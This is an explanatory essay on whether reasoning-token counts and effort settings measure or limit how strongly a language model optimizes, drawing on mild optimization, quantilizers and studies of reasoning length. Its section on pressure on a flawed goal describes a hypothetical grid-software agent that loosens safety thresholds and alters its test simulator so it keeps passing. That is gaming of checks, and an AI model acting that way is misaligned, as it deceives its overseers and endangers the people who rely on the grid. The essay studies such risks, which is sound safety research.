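# Reasoning-Token Counts as a Measure of How Much a Model Optimizes

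## Reasoning tokens and the case for counting them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text before it gives its answer. Most of today's leading language models work this way, and on a hard problem the intermediate text can be as long as a book chapter. Developers and customers often use that length to gauge how much work the model is doing. Some people also hope that limiting the length would make a model pursue its goals less forcefully. Both ideas depend on what the token count measures.

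### Tokens, forward passes and traces

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rare word may be three or four. To produce text, the software that runs the model feeds all the tokens so far through the network, which returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, and in a standard model it produces one token. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 forward passes.

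The network has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. To answer 47 × 86 immediately, it has to find the first digit of the product in one pass. If it first writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, it can use both results when it adds them to get 4,042. This text is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and its tokens are reasoning tokens, which some providers call thinking tokens.

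A pair of markers usually separates the reasoning trace from the answer. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Sebastian Raschka calls these markers cosmetic because they let training code and user interfaces tell the two apart and hide the trace if needed, but a model that never saw them would probably reason about as well. Counting depends on them, though, since a reasoning token is by definition one that falls between them.

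Models learned to write long traces partly through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, not only by copying long examples. OpenAI's o1 popularized reasoning models in 2024, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for this training with its model R1. As Raschka describes it, the model attempts a mathematics or coding problem, and a program checks the result with a symbolic algebra tool for mathematics, or a compiler or set of tests for code. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and training then makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the markers. It did not reward the content of the trace, and when it tried scoring that content, it found that this did not help. Even so, a variant trained only with this reinforcement learning came to write out intermediate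 steps and go back to correct its own mistakes.

That reward does not penalise length, so if another paragraph of checking makes a right answer slightly more likely, training favours writing it. R1 did end up writing at length even on simple prompts.

### Budgets and effort settings

Long traces are slow and expensive to generate, and developers soon gave users ways to shorten them. A token budget limits how many reasoning tokens a model may generate. An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, shifts how many it tends to generate without fixing a number.

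Software can enforce a budget from outside the model. In Raschka's example of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the program calling the model prompts it to finish reasoning near the limit. If the model still hasn't closed its trace, the program inserts the closing marker and the model goes on to the answer. NVIDIA prepared the model for such interruptions by training it on traces cut off at random points, each followed by the original final answer.

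A model has to learn to follow an effort setting. One method is to put the setting in the prompt during reinforcement learning and vary the length penalty to match. Thinking Machines Lab did this for its model Inkling, using effort settings between 0 and 1, with a larger penalty per token at lower settings. For Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot used a harsher rule on simple checkable tasks. Any response over the budget received a reward of −1, while a wrong answer received 0. Moonshot trained separate versions under tighter and tighter budgets, then merged their behaviour into one model. Developers can also fine-tune a model on example responses of the desired length, and may combine the two methods. OpenAI has not published how it trains its own settings.

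Commercial providers let users adjust how much a model reasons, but they don't promise a strict token budget. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to the setting on Claude models, lists five levels, from low to max, and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting applies to everything the model generates, including visible text and calls to outside tools, although on Claude Fable 5.2 it barely changes the length of replies. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at the low level, and at max it always reasons, with no constraint on depth. OpenAI also presents its setting as guidance on how much to think, and adds that its models use fewer tokens on easier tasks at any setting. Google offers similar levels for its Gemini 3 models but cautions that even the lowest, "minimal", does not guarantee that reasoning is off.

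These companies are phasing out numerical budgets that cover only reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the older control, which accepts any budget of at least 1,024 tokens and treats it as a target, though the model may use far fewer. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject requests that include such a budget. Google introduced a budget with Gemini 2.5 but now recommends levels instead. Google's *Thinking* calls the budget a soft limit, which the model may exceed or fall short of.

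All three companies do offer a firm limit on total output, which counts reasoning and answer together, and they enforce it by cutting the text off. Google's *Gemini thinking* states that this limit does not change how the model allocates its reasoning. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it returns a truncated answer or none, and the customer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for this reason. A customer can ask for less reasoning or cut off the output at a fixed point, but cannot request exactly 5,000 reasoning tokens followed by a complete answer.

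### Why a price on thinking might produce restraint

Saving money is reason enough for these controls. The hope that they might also limit how hard a model pursues its goals rests on a separate argument.

People who give a machine a goal rarely write down exactly what they want. For example, a hospital might tell a scheduling program to minimize waiting times. The program could shorten waits by moving staff to the busy hours, and shorten them further by turning away the patients who take longest to treat. It will probably find the second plan if it keeps searching for the best possible score, but probably not if it stops at the first decent schedule. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing it to the extreme, and it is appealing because errors in the written goal then do less damage.

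Megan Kinniment, an AI researcher, suggests in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* that a penalty for thinking might bring this about. An embedded agent's thinking is itself a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a computation on a chip, so its goal can include a penalty for that thinking. Because finding and comparing plans takes computation, such an agent benefits from searching further only while the expected improvement in the plan outweighs the penalty for the extra computation. Kinniment notes that animals and people face the same trade-off, and that people choosing among many options often settle for one that is good enough.

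A toy example makes the argument exact. A machine sells tickets at a price c, and each ticket carries a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one, for a payoff equal to its number. When should the player stop buying?

Let b be the best number so far. The next ticket beats b with probability 1 − b. When it does, the improvement averages (1 − b)/2, because the new number is equally likely to fall anywhere between b and 1. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more ticket:

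(1 − b)² / 2

Buying makes sense while this exceeds c. The player should therefore stop as soon as

b > 1 − √(2c)

Deciding whether to buy another ticket requires looking only one ticket ahead. The best number so far never falls, so the expected gain from the next ticket can only shrink or stay the same. Once a ticket is not worth its price, no later ticket will be.

At a price of 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One ticket in five clears it, so the player buys five on average and cashes in a ticket worth 0.9 on average. At a quarter of that price, 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the player buys twice as many tickets, ten on average. If tickets are free, the player has no reason to stop short of 1. If the price is above 0.5, a ticket costs more than the average number printed on one, so the player does best to buy none.

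This player purely maximizes the payoff minus the cost of the tickets, but to someone who watched only the purchases, it would look like a satisficer, an agent that accepts the first option above some bar and looks no further. The player's bar follows from weighing the likely gain from another ticket against its price. If the tickets stand for candidate plans and the price for the computation needed to find and assess each one, an agent that maximizes without reservation will still settle for a good enough plan. Kinniment sees a possible advantage in this over building in a satisficing rule directly. Stopping early already serves the agent's goal best, so the agent might keep doing so even after reflecting on its own behavior.

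The example assumes a flat penalty on computation, independent draws and an agent that knows the odds. Kinniment calls the argument rough and exploratory, and does not expect a straightforward version to make real agents stably mild. Kinniment also warns that an agent might avoid the penalty by delegating computation.

A cap limits search less efficiently than a price does. A player with five free tickets and no chance of a sixth will use all five, and the best of them averages 5/6, or about 0.83. A player who pays 0.02 a ticket also buys five on average, but the best ticket averages 0.9, because that player stops early after a lucky draw and keeps buying after bad ones. Either way, the search ends well before the player finds a perfect ticket.

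Developers of reasoning models already work with the same trade-off, stated in tokens. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, write it as

J = E[R − λT]

where R is the reward for the task, T the number of tokens, λ the price of each token and E the expected value. The user picks λ according to how much the answer is worth. A low effort setting acts much like a high λ.

Kleinman and colleagues point out that the formula is a poor training target if λ is fixed, because the model can never earn a positive net reward on a problem that needs many tokens, so it learns not to attempt it. A fixed budget has a related flaw, since whoever sets it has to know in advance how hard the problem is. Their own method rewards a correct answer only if it stays within a requested fraction of a length based on the model's correct solutions to the same problem.

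### The four premises

Kinniment's argument is about computation of any kind. Carrying it over to reasoning models by way of the token count takes four premises:

1. The counted tokens cover nearly all of the model's run-time computation, that is, the computation it performs in use as opposed to in training.
2. Each token stands for about the same amount of computation.
3. That computation goes into searching for better outcomes.
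4. Capping the count therefore caps the pressure on outcomes, or what theorists call optimization power and measure in bits.

If the first two hold, the count measures computation. The third concerns what the computation is for, and the fourth treats limiting the count as a way to restrain the model. Someone could accept that the count measures computation and still doubt that limiting it would restrain the model.

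Both premises have some support. The way a standard model generates text supports the first. The network computes only during forward passes, each pass yields a token, and on hard problems the trace is often far longer than the answer. OpenAI says its models usually generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The second premise is plausible because the same network with the same layers runs for every token, so the thousandth token should take roughly as much computation as the tenth.

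The third claim is appealing because reasoning traces are full of attempts, checks and changes of direction. It is natural to read each abandoned approach as a candidate plan that the model considered and did not use, like one of the player's tickets. If that reading is right, the fourth claim follows in the same way as the result for the player with only five tickets. Fewer tokens would mean fewer candidate plans, so the model would be less likely to find the extreme one.

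The count is also easy to obtain, without inspecting the network or reading the trace. OpenAI hides the text of the trace but bills reasoning tokens as output and reports their number with each response. Anthropic and Google also report it. In one of Google's sample requests, a Gemini model solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0, and the usage record shows 886 thinking tokens out of a total of 1,525. Measuring the computation directly would require details of the model and the hardware that companies seldom disclose, and measuring search directly would require a way to recognize it inside the network. A token limit requires only the reported count, and software can enforce it by ending the trace.

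## What it means to say how much a model optimizes

The fourth premise is about optimization power, a quantity that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, proposed in 2008 in the essays *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Calculating it requires a list of the possible outcomes and a ranking of them by the optimizer's own preferences. Take the outcome that the optimizer reached, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total number. The smaller this share, the smaller the target the optimizer hit. Minus the base-2 logarithm of the share gives the answer in bits:

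optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

For example, an antenna with ten on/off switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Suppose a program searches for a strong signal and ends on the fourth-best setting. The share of settings at least that good is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so the optimization power is 8 bits. It would be 10 bits for the best setting and 0 for the worst.

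The formula doesn't depend on how the program found the setting, so the same number of bits can take very different numbers of measurements. A program with a record of this antenna could retrieve the setting without measuring anything. A program with no information about the antenna could try settings at random, with repeats allowed, until the signal is at least that strong. This takes 256 tries on average, and each further bit doubles the number. Trying all 1,024 settings is certain to find the best one, which is worth 10 bits. But if each switch helps or hurts the signal regardless of the others, 11 measurements are enough to find it. The program measures the signal once at the start and once after flipping each switch, and keeps only the flips that help.

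### Results and the search behind them

"How much a model optimizes" can mean the result it achieves, the search it performs at run time, or the pressure it puts on a goal that its designers specified imperfectly. Yudkowsky's formula measures the result. The amount of run-time search is the number of candidates the model generates and compares.

Some researchers reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search. *Notes on Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2023) defines an optimizer as a system that searches a space of possibilities for ones that score high on some objective. The algorithm that trains a neural network fits this definition. The trained network fits it only if it also searches internally, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best.

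A system can get a good result with little search because the search happened earlier. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights toward whatever scores better, and the weights store what worked. A network trained on thousands of antennas might produce a good setting for a new one in a single forward pass. Yudkowsky describes a similar division of labor in Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, and the machine then searched anew in every game.

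A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that checkers no longer required any optimization power, because a program could already play it provably perfectly. Yudkowsky disagreed and called that program the most powerful optimizer possible for checkers, though perhaps not the most efficient. By the formula Yudkowsky is right, since perfect play reaches the top of the ranking. The commenter was asking how much work remained to be done, which the formula doesn't measure.

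A good result can also come from luck. One in 256 randomly chosen antenna settings scores at least 8 bits without any search. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about the process that produced it, so a fair test has to average over many attempts.

### Pressure on a flawed goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its designers reward it for keeping outages low and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Its score improves while the danger of a major blackout grows. An agent acting at random would probably do little damage, because even getting a code change accepted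 takes skill.

To define pressure, Marklund and colleagues start with a safe baseline, a probability distribution P₀ over policies, or ways of acting. The agent moves to the distribution P that maximizes

λ × (expected score) − KL(P ∥ P₀)

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far P has moved from the baseline. The number λ is the pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at the baseline. As λ grows, the score matters more relative to the divergence, and the agent increasingly favors the highest-scoring policies.

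*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition. An optimizer with power k changes the probabilities of different states of the world. When k is zero, the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the expected value by the agent's own standards never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability lies on the states the agent values most. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the agent's value for that state, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula of Marklund and colleagues has a solution of the same form, with λ in place of k.

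The danger shows up in a railway junction that Cross and colleagues use as an illustration. Two trains approach two switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7, and turning only the first at 0.4. Turning both causes a crash, which people value at 0. The agent's values match in the first three cases, but through a flaw in training it values the crash at 1. Suppose that the crash starts with a probability of 1 percent and the other three outcomes with 33 percent each. The Boltzmann formula then gives:

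| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 9 | 6% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |

Some pressure helps, because the agent's values are mostly right and it moves away from needless turns. More pressure is harmful, because the agent's one error is at the top of its ranking. Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. They prove that, unless the baseline policies are all equally good, some imperfect goal and some positive amount of pressure will beat the baseline, however little designers can convey about what they want. The proof does not show how to find the right amount.

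The junction example also shows the difference between optimization pressure and results. When Yudkowsky's formula uses the starting probabilities instead of a simple count, the crash scores 6.6 bits and the outcome people prefer scores only 1.6, because the formula uses the agent's own ranking of outcomes. A high score is good only if that ranking is right.

Cross and colleagues prove that in a world with continuously varying states, any test of whether an agent's values nearly match people's on nearly all states will let some catastrophic values through. They add that the proof shows only that such values exist, not that training would produce them. Their example also depends on how rare the crash is initially and how highly the agent rates it.

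### What mild optimization limits

Taylor et al. (2016) describe mild optimization as pursuing goals "without trying too hard". Its purpose is to limit optimization pressure on a flawed goal, although the phrase sounds like a limit on effort.

*Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a very capable AI that is asked to paint one car pink. The easiest way might be to build a second AI that pursues the goal without restraint. The first AI would then have made little effort, but its solution would not be mild. The entry therefore counts the optimizing power of anything the AI builds toward the AI's own limit.

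Settling for a good enough result does not solve the problem either. An AI that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of producing a pink car could choose a mild plan, but it could also take over every paint factory to raise the chance to 99.999999 percent.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer that limits optimization pressure more directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, contrasts it with an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from a top fraction of them. If the fraction is 1/256, no action can become more than 256 times as likely as it was in the baseline. A disastrous action with a baseline chance of one in a million would rise to at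 most about one in 3,900.

Quantilizers also show that mild behavior may take a lot of computation. Without a shortcut, a quantilizer that picks at random from the four best of 1,024 antenna settings has to measure all of them. A program that recalls the single best setting optimizes harder but measures none. Limiting search might still reduce optimization pressure in a particular system, depending on whether the pressure comes from run-time search or was already in the weights.

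### Objections to the measure

For text, the same model answering without a reasoning trace is a more useful baseline than one in which all outcomes are equally likely. Counting every outcome once assumes the equal-likelihood baseline, which would give any dull remark an enormous score because random strings of tokens are almost never sentences. With the no-trace baseline, if the model solves a problem in one attempt out of four without a trace, a correct answer counts as 2 bits of optimization.

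Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, doubted that anyone can choose a baseline in a principled way. One imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but with all possible worlds as the baseline, pressing the first counts as vastly more bits of optimization. A baseline that took account of the buttons would give a more sensible answer, since someone pressing one at random would get the best world half the time, but the commenter responded that finding the right baseline is then most of the problem.

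Another commenter pointed out that the more an observer knows about an optimizer, the less surprising its success becomes. A passenger who trusts the driver expects to reach the airport, so arriving seems to involve no optimization. The reply was that the baseline has to describe what would happen without the optimizer, so the passenger should compare the trip with one where the car turns at random. This works when it is clear what to leave out, but a reasoning model offers at least two choices. If the baseline leaves out only the trace, the score measures what the reasoning added. If it also leaves out the training, the score includes the search stored in the weights.

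The number of bits also depends on how the outcomes are divided up. If the only outcomes are "at least one pink car" and "no pink car", then painting one car pink and covering a continent with pink cars count as the same number of bits. Their bit counts can differ only if the list of outcomes includes side effects and the ranking separates outcomes with different side effects.

It may also be hard to know what the optimizer prefers. Any sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimization if someone decides afterward that it was the goal. Yudkowsky's answer is that assuming a goal must shorten the whole description of what happened, including the description of the goal. Describing a random sequence of 30 flips as the goal takes about 30 bits, so it saves nothing. "Win the game" is a short description that predicts how thousands of chess games end. The test is harder to apply to a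 language model, whose behavior might fit the user's request, the reward used in training, or a mixture of the two.

In *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 online discussion, one participant objected that bits measure how hard an answer is to find, not how good it is. The participant saw no reason to fear an AI whose answer is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but barely better. Others replied that some problems leave little room for improvement. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, another hundred bits of optimization can add almost no value. This reply defends bits as a measure of rarity, but someone worried about harm still needs to know what effects the rare outcome would have.

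### Whether to divide by resources

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power ignores the computing resources used, and critics noted that exhaustive search would then beat every other method. Defenders replied in the 2012 discussion that resource use affects the result anyway. A program that needs ten years to search its options but has only one year will probably achieve nothing. The score therefore describes a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, rather than an algorithm alone.

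Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence, as opposed to power, by dividing the bits of optimization by the resources used. *Optimization* cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who argued that lines of code should be counted as resources used rather than as output. Reasoning tokens should be counted the same way. If two models reach the same answer, the one that used fewer tokens optimized more efficiently, so treating a longer trace as more optimization mistakes the resources used for the result.

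Dividing bits of optimization by operations also has a flaw, as Yudkowsky later acknowledged. A system that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations has the same ratio as one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. But random trial would need about a trillion tries to reach 40 bits and about a trillion trillion to reach 80, so the second system is almost certainly much better designed.

Anyone trying to limit harm has a stronger reason not to divide by the resources a model uses. A system that causes a disaster with few resources is no safer than one that needs many. Efficiency is some indication of how well a model reasons, but the danger depends on the outcomes it can bring about.

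### Other ways to measure optimization

The formula uses only the order of outcomes, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers whether a better measure could also use the size of the differences between them. One proposal measures each outcome's value relative to the worst outcome, then takes the share of the baseline's expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This share depends heavily on the worst outcome. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 9, achieving the best outcome scores 0.15 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises that score to 1.58 bits, although the possible outcomes are the same.

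A second proposal comes from the researcher John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing expected value is equivalent to reducing the expected number of bits needed to describe outcomes in a suitable code. But the difference in bits between two actions depends on the scale used to state the values, which is arbitrary. Doubling all the values, for example, doubles the difference.

The review then lists six formal requirements for a measure. It should change smoothly, ignore the scale and the zero point of the values, equal zero when expected value is unchanged, rise whenever expected value rises, and treat a gamble as the average of its parts. The review proves that any measure meeting all six is just expected value on a chosen scale, counted from the baseline. Yudkowsky's formula breaks several of the requirements. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. Under his formula,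 a certain 3 scores 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between 0 and 4 averages 0.79 bits, despite its lower expected value of 2.

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the requirement about gambles. In Garrabrant's version, the amount of optimization is the smallest change to the baseline, measured by KL divergence, that would achieve an expected value at least as high as the system's, so changes that do not help are not counted. This is close to the pressure that Marklund and colleagues study. KL divergence also has a simple upper bound when a system picks the best of several independent answers.

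Two proposals from 2026 keep a baseline or a measurement in bits but drop the full ranking. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) introduces "rare-valid lift", how much a system raises the probability of futures that meet the task's rules but would be unlikely if it did nothing. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) measures the length of the hint a system needs to produce an acceptable output within a fixed budget. If one of 256 numbered random attempts succeeds, an 8-bit hint is enough to identify it.

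Qin and Zhang also remove a tool, a search step or an answer checker and record how much longer the hint has to be. The increase measures that part's contribution, though it can depend on which other parts are present. In small experiments with reversed text, chess moves, protein sequences, question answering and stories, the added parts shortened the hints. A researcher could treat a reasoning budget as another part and measure how many bits shorter it makes the hint.

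### What a token count would have to match

To measure the result of optimization, a token count would have to rise with the bits gained over a fixed baseline. A researcher could set the baseline by having the model answer each problem many times without reasoning. If one attempt in four succeeds, a correct answer counts as 2 bits, and if one in a thousand does, it counts as about 10. Traces of equal length would also have to correspond to roughly equal gains, even when they come from different models.

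To measure run-time search, the reasoning-token count would have to track the number of candidates the model generates and compares, including those it considers inside a forward pass and never writes down. Repeating a step or explaining an answer at length should not raise the count. Checking this requires counting the candidates independently, from the text of the trace or from the activity inside the network.

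If "how much a model optimizes" means how much pressure it puts on a flawed goal, the token count should track how far the model's behavior shifts from a safe baseline toward whatever the written goal rewards. In a coding task with weak tests, one sign of this shift is how often the model passes by tampering with the tests. A correlation between trace length and tampering alone would not justify capping reasoning tokens, because difficult problems might cause both. A researcher would have to give the same model the same problem under different caps and see whether it tampers less when it has fewer tokens.

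## Token counts within a single model: difficulty, effort and accuracy

According to the third premise, a model's run-time computation goes into searching for better outcomes. If so, longer traces should reflect more search. This is most likely to be true when comparing single traces from the same model, because differences in model size or design cannot distort the comparison and no parallel attempts are left out of the count.

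### Harder questions draw longer traces

The best-known evidence comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave the same problems to human volunteers and reasoning models. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they didn't time the models because running time depends more on hardware than on the effort a problem takes. Of the seven types of problem, arithmetic was the easiest and the ARC challenge was the hardest. In the ARC challenge, the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

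Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that DeepSeek-R1 produced longer traces on problems that took people longer. Within a type of problem, the correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.57, so length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in time. Between the averages for the seven types, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points and mostly reflects that arithmetic is quick and grid puzzles are slow for both people and models.

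Part of such a correlation could come from reading, since longer questions take people more time to read and may also lead models to write longer traces. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) removed this effect statistically. 120 people each answered 40 questions from a set of 160, choosing which of two explanations better connected the start and end of a short story. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose these questions because their form doesn't reveal how hard they are, so a model can't write a longer trace just because it recognizes a hard type of problem.

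With question length controlled, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that Arthur told to think step by step. It was 0.33 for R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base, but the difference could be due to chance. Training a model to reason may therefore add little to a pattern that ordinary models already show.

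Arthur also found that the token count from a single run, such as a customer would read on one reply, is a noisy measurement. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, averaging 25 randomly varied runs per question raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, and the estimate took 19 runs to become stable.

Hu and Wang tested smaller differences in difficulty within arithmetic. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit ones, each written in digits and in words. Across two GPT-OSS models and three effort settings, the harder version used more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, and the other was nearly a tie. The 48 are not independent, because the same 16 comparisons recur at each effort setting, and many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Carrying reliably slows people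 down when a sum is in digits but not when it is in words, and GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model, showed the same contrast in its token counts.

In other tests, models also mostly wrote more on harder problems. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a benchmark of 40 tasks in mathematics, science, language and code, each with 30 variants of increasing difficulty. Most of the ten models tested wrote more on the harder variants, although the smallest wrote less on harder language tasks. This pattern may not hold for problems that don't give a model much to reason about. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words and found no general match between token counts and human response times, though OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer.

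### Length as a sign of difficulty

These results show that trace length increases with difficulty, but search is only one possible reason. A student who has learned to write a page on hard exam questions and one line on easy ones would produce the same pattern without considering more ideas on the hard ones. In 2026, three letters in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the MIT study, made versions of this point.

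In a letter, Marin Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike in some respect while working in entirely different ways. A match in measured effort between people and models therefore does not show that they share a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were reporting an empirical regularity that deserves an explanation, not claiming that people and models run the same algorithm. The regularity is weak evidence about whether models search, because there is no agreed mechanism behind it and it is compatible with search and with several alternatives.

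Y. Hu questioned in a letter whether the text of a trace represents the computation behind it, since the tokens might help the model produce what comes next without faithfully recording how it reaches the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to track how much thinking a problem takes. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the network. These points support using length as a rough measure of thinking, but they weaken the case for reading the trace as a list of candidate plans. If the words don't record the computation, an approach abandoned in the text may not correspond to a plan the network assessed and rejected.

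Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made the most direct challenge in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, because they varied the length of the trace and measured the effect on accuracy. They ran GPT-OSS-120B on six of the MIT tasks without a trace and at low, medium and high effort, and accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, while people took longer over the two-digit sums. Their explanation is that developers train models on examples in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations, so the models may only be reproducing that pattern.

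De Varda and colleagues answered that traces are linked to accuracy and do capture the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. On the two-digit sums, the disagreement is partly about sample size. Vankov and colleagues used 12 problems, while Hu and Wang used 168 and found that the difference is usually in the expected direction but can be tiny. An earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues counts against the simplest form of the explanation from training examples. It tested smaller models trained to copy the traces of reasoning models. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human response times was only 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they copied. If imitating long demonstrations were enough to produce the pattern, the smaller models should have kept more of it. Reinforcement learning could still have taught the original models to write at length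 on problems that look hard, whether or not the extra text contains any search.

The Decoder's report also describes a stricter test than whether token counts rise with difficulty. If tokens measure work, a model should use about as many tokens on two questions combined into one as on the two asked separately. Researchers combined 250 pairs of tasks from MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and none of the ten models met this standard.

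### Turning up the effort

Varying the effort setting gives a cleaner comparison because the model and the question stay fixed. Hu and Wang found that the setting hardly changed trace length on their tasks. In arithmetic, traces averaged about the same length at high effort as at low effort. The setting had more effect on logic and relational problems, where traces were already longer, but the change was still small compared with the differences between tasks. They conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit that these problems rarely reach, while training determines how many tokens each problem receives.

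Hu and Wang also report that the match with human response times stayed the same at all three effort settings, and they take this as evidence that the match is robust. This is weak evidence because, as their method section explains, changing the setting mostly did not alter the traces. Part of Vankov and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, since low and high effort should give similar accuracy if they produce similar traces. Their condition with no trace avoids this problem, but reasoning has little room to improve accuracy on easy tasks, and reasoning models already answer nearly all of the arithmetic correctly.

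Effort settings have much larger effects elsewhere. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested models on multi-step decisions, some with nudges such as a preselected option. For GPT-5, the estimated cost of reasoning rose nearly 30-fold from minimal to low effort, and more than 100-fold from minimal to medium. Preselecting an option alone roughly tripled the cost for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the model reasoned about whether to accept it.

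Even when a higher effort setting lengthens the trace, the answers may hardly improve. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Going from high to extra-high effort raised the share of cost spent on reasoning from 76.7 to 85.5 percent, and the study found that such increases generally improved accuracy only slightly. The extra tokens therefore added few bits of optimization power. The model may have searched and found nothing better, or it may have used the tokens for something other than search, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

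### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose to measure effort inside the network instead of counting tokens. Their deep-thinking ratio rests on the idea that the network makes a rough guess at the next token in its early layers and revises it in later ones. An easy token settles early, and a hard one keeps changing until near the end. They compute the ratio as follows:

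1. For each token, take the network's internal state after every layer and convert it into probabilities for the next token, using the conversion that the model normally applies only after the last layer. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.
2. Compare each of these predictions with the final one, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common.
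3. Find the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. This is the token's settling depth.
4. Label the token "deep-thinking" if it settles at least 85 percent of the way through the layers. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so the cutoff is layer 31.
5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the number of all tokens in the output.

For two predictions p and q, the divergence is

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

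where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose the final layer gives "13" a probability of 90 percent and "12" a probability of 10 percent. A layer with those probabilities reversed has a divergence of 0.53 from the final prediction, so the token has not settled. A layer that rates the two equally has a divergence of 0.15, so the token counts as settled even though the network is still undecided. The rule also ignores what happens afterward. Once a prediction has come close enough, later layers can move it away again without changing the settling depth.

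In a sample output, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after a plus or equals sign settled late. The answer "13" settled late when it first appeared and earlier when the model repeated it. This fits the idea that late settling marks where a model works something out.

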